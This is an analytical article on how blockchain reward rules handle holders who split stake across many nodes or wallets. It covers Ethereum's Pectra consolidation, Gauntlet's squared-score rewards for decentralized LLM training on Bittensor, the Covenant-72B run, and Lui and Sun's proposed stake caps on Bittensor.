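Ethereum's Pectra upgrade raised the maximum stake per node from 32 ETH to 2,048 ETH in 2025, so a holder can now combine 64 nodes of 32 ETH each into one. According to A41's *Post-Pectra in Practice*, the change was meant to reduce the overhead from nodes' votes on the state of the blockchain, since every node sends its own.

Consolidation is voluntary and does not change the reward per ETH. Its benefits for a holder are mostly practical. One node is easier to manage than 64, and rewards left in a node can now earn further rewards. Previously, the holder had to save up another 32 ETH and open a new node to earn on them. Small holders also benefit, since someone with 40 ETH can now earn on all of it instead of only 32.

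Some holders may still prefer many nodes because a fault affecting one node can now put up to 2,048 ETH at risk. Separate nodes do not reduce this risk if they all fail together, because Ethereum's correlated penalties depend on the total stake involved.

The Ethereum Foundation's small number of keys shows how far one willing holder can consolidate its stake, but not how many others have done the same. A41 built a public dashboard that tracks the number of active nodes relative to staked ETH and consolidation by each entity. The entity figures are a better guide to whether splitting has declined, because the overall ratio would also fall if people with a single small node stopped staking.

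Ethereum could go further and pay holders to consolidate, but a bonus would bring back the conflict with small holders. Suppose a full node with 2,048 ETH earned 3.3% a year and a node with 32 ETH earned 3%. Someone with 64 of the smaller nodes would gain about 6 ETH a year by merging them. A home staker with only 32 ETH couldn't earn the higher rate without joining a pool.

### Squared scores in Gauntlet

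*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, which runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays for AI work. Anyone can register a node, which Gauntlet calls a peer, and help train a shared language model. In each round, nodes train on some data and propose changes to the model. A *validator*, a Bittensor participant who grades other people's work, tests some of these changes to see how much each improves the model's predictions.

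Individual test results vary a lot from round to round, so Gauntlet ranks the nodes it tests against one another and keeps a running rating for each, like a chess rating. It multiplies this rating by a second score, which measures whether the node trained on its assigned data. The second score defends against people who copy someone else's work or submit the same work under several names. It also acts as a resource test of the kind Douceur described, with computing power as the resource, because a holder with two nodes has to train both.

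If $p_i$ is a node's final score and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest score of any node, its share of the reward is

$$\frac{(p_i - p_{\min})^2}{\sum_j (p_j - p_{\min})^2}.$$

Lidin and colleagues say they chose an exponent of 2 to increase competition and encourage people to register a few strong nodes instead of many weak ones. In their example, someone with ten graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the training, should use them all to produce one good contribution instead of registering ten nodes.

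Whether the squares achieve this depends on how much the score rises with computing power. Suppose a node with computing power $q$ has a score that exceeds the lowest one by an amount proportional to $q^a$. Squaring makes its weight proportional to $q^{2a}$, which is a power curve with an exponent of $2a$. Dividing the computing power equally among ten nodes then has this effect:

| How score rises with computing power | Combined weight of ten nodes, relative to one |
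|---|---|
| In proportion ($a = 1$) | 10% |
| $a = 0.75$ | 32% |
| As the square root ($a = 0.5$) | 100% |
| $a = 0.25$ | 316% |

Squaring the scores deters an equal split only if the score rises faster than the square root of computing power. This is far from certain, because diminishing returns are common in AI training. With a rating based on rankings, a node that already beats nearly all its rivals also has little to gain from using more GPUs.

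Subtracting the lowest score strengthens the deterrent for anyone whose new nodes would be among the weakest, since those nodes would earn almost nothing. But under the formula as published, it could also make a deliberately bad node useful to its owner. Suppose three nodes have scores of 10, 6 and 5. After subtracting 5 and squaring, their weights are 25, 1 and 0, so the second node gets about 4% of the reward. If its owner registers a fourth node that scores 0, the weights become 100, 36, 25 and 0, and the second node's share rises to about 22%. The share rises because subtracting 0 instead of 5 leaves the other three scores proportionally closer together.

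Influence over the model follows a different rule from pay. In the first training run, the 15 highest-scoring nodes had equal influence on every update, so a holder with two nodes in the top 15 had twice the influence of a holder with one. This could matter to someone who wants to sabotage the model, but not to someone who only wants to be paid.

### Two training runs

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. In a separate simulation, a node that trained on twice as much data as a standard one earned a clearly higher rating. Squaring can deter splitting only if larger contributions earn higher ratings, but the simulation did not compare one large node with several small ones run by the same person, or an exponent of 2 with an exponent of 1.

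In the first half of the live run, the model improved faster than a conventionally trained one with the same number of participants and a standard amount of data for each. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were processing more data or tuning their methods. They estimate that the run used 100 to 200 billion tokens, the small pieces of text a language model processes. Divided among 15 nodes, that is 0.8 to 1.7 times the standard amount per round. The range is too wide to tell whether participants had built stronger nodes, and it does not show how many nodes each of them owned.

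*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and much larger run, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run used Gauntlet to score and select nodes, but the paper doesn't give an exponent for the rewards, so it isn't clear whether the run still used squaring.

Each node was expected to have at least eight powerful GPUs. An average of 24.4 nodes were active at a time, and about 16.9 of them contributed to each update, out of a maximum of 20. The hardware requirement alone would have kept most people from running several nodes, so the small number of nodes is not evidence that the reward rule discouraged splitting.

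The standard training procedure may even have encouraged owners of larger machines to split them into several nodes. It gave every node the same number of training steps per round and the same amount of data per step. If a node with sixteen GPUs couldn't raise its score much by doing more than this standard amount of training, its owner could have earned more by registering two nodes with eight GPUs each, even with squared scores. *Covenant-72B* reports that some participants contributed more than the minimum, but not how many nodes they used.

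At least 70 different node identities contributed over the whole run. *Covenant-72B* treats this as a lower limit on the number of participants, because an identity can change owners. But one owner can also hold several identities at once, so the true number of participants could be higher or lower than 70.

### Stake, rewards and proposed caps on Bittensor

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, studied Bittensor, the network that Gauntlet runs on. It consists of many *subnets*, each a separate market for one kind of AI work. Miners do the work and validators grade it. Lui and Sun collected daily records for 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025, just before a major change to how the network values subnets.

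In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake and received about 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake. These figures count wallets, so if some holders had several, even fewer people were in control.

Lui and Sun also measured how closely rewards correlated with stake and performance. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

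| Correlation | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80–0.95 | 0.50–0.80 |
| Performance and reward | About 0.50 | 0.10–0.30 |

For validators, the strong link with stake is part of the design, because stake helps determine their pay. Lui and Sun conclude that miners' rewards are also driven mainly by stake, but there is reason to doubt this. By their own account, the formula bases a miner's pay on validators' grades, weighted by the *validators'* stake, and doesn't include the miner's own stake. Miners who earn a lot may accumulate more stake because they leave their rewards in the network. The correlations also don't show whether large wallets earn more per token than small ones, so we can't tell from them whether splitting stake would have been profitable.

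Lui and Sun recommend capping each wallet's effective stake at the 88th percentile, the level that 88% of wallets don't exceed, to make it harder for a small group to control a subnet. In their data, this raises the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. They also test concave curves, including square roots and logarithms, which make a majority only two to three times as hard to assemble.

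All these tests keep the existing wallets fixed, and Lui and Sun do not consider what would happen if large holders opened more. In the running example, the large holder could easily get round the cap. With one wallet of 40 units and sixty of 1 unit, the 88th percentile is 1 unit, so the cap cuts the large holder's share of effective stake from 40% to 1/61, or 1.6%. Splitting the 40 units into forty wallets of 1 unit would restore the full 40%, but ten wallets of 4 units would be enough. Those ten would make up more than 12% of all wallets, so the 88th percentile would rise to 4 units and the cap would no longer reduce the holder's stake.

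Lui and Sun's proposals for rewarding performance differ in how much they would encourage splitting. One adds a bonus of up to 20% to each wallet's existing reward, depending on its performance score. If a holder's new wallets perform as well as the old one and share its basic reward, the total doesn't change. Another, composite scoring, pays miners according to a weighted average of their current rank and their performance score. Suppose a miner has a rank of 0.1 and a performance score of 0.8, and rank counts for 80% of the average. One wallet gets $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.24$. If the miner splits into two wallets that share the rank equally but each keep the full performance score, the wallets get 0.40 between them, because each receives the full 0.16 for performance.
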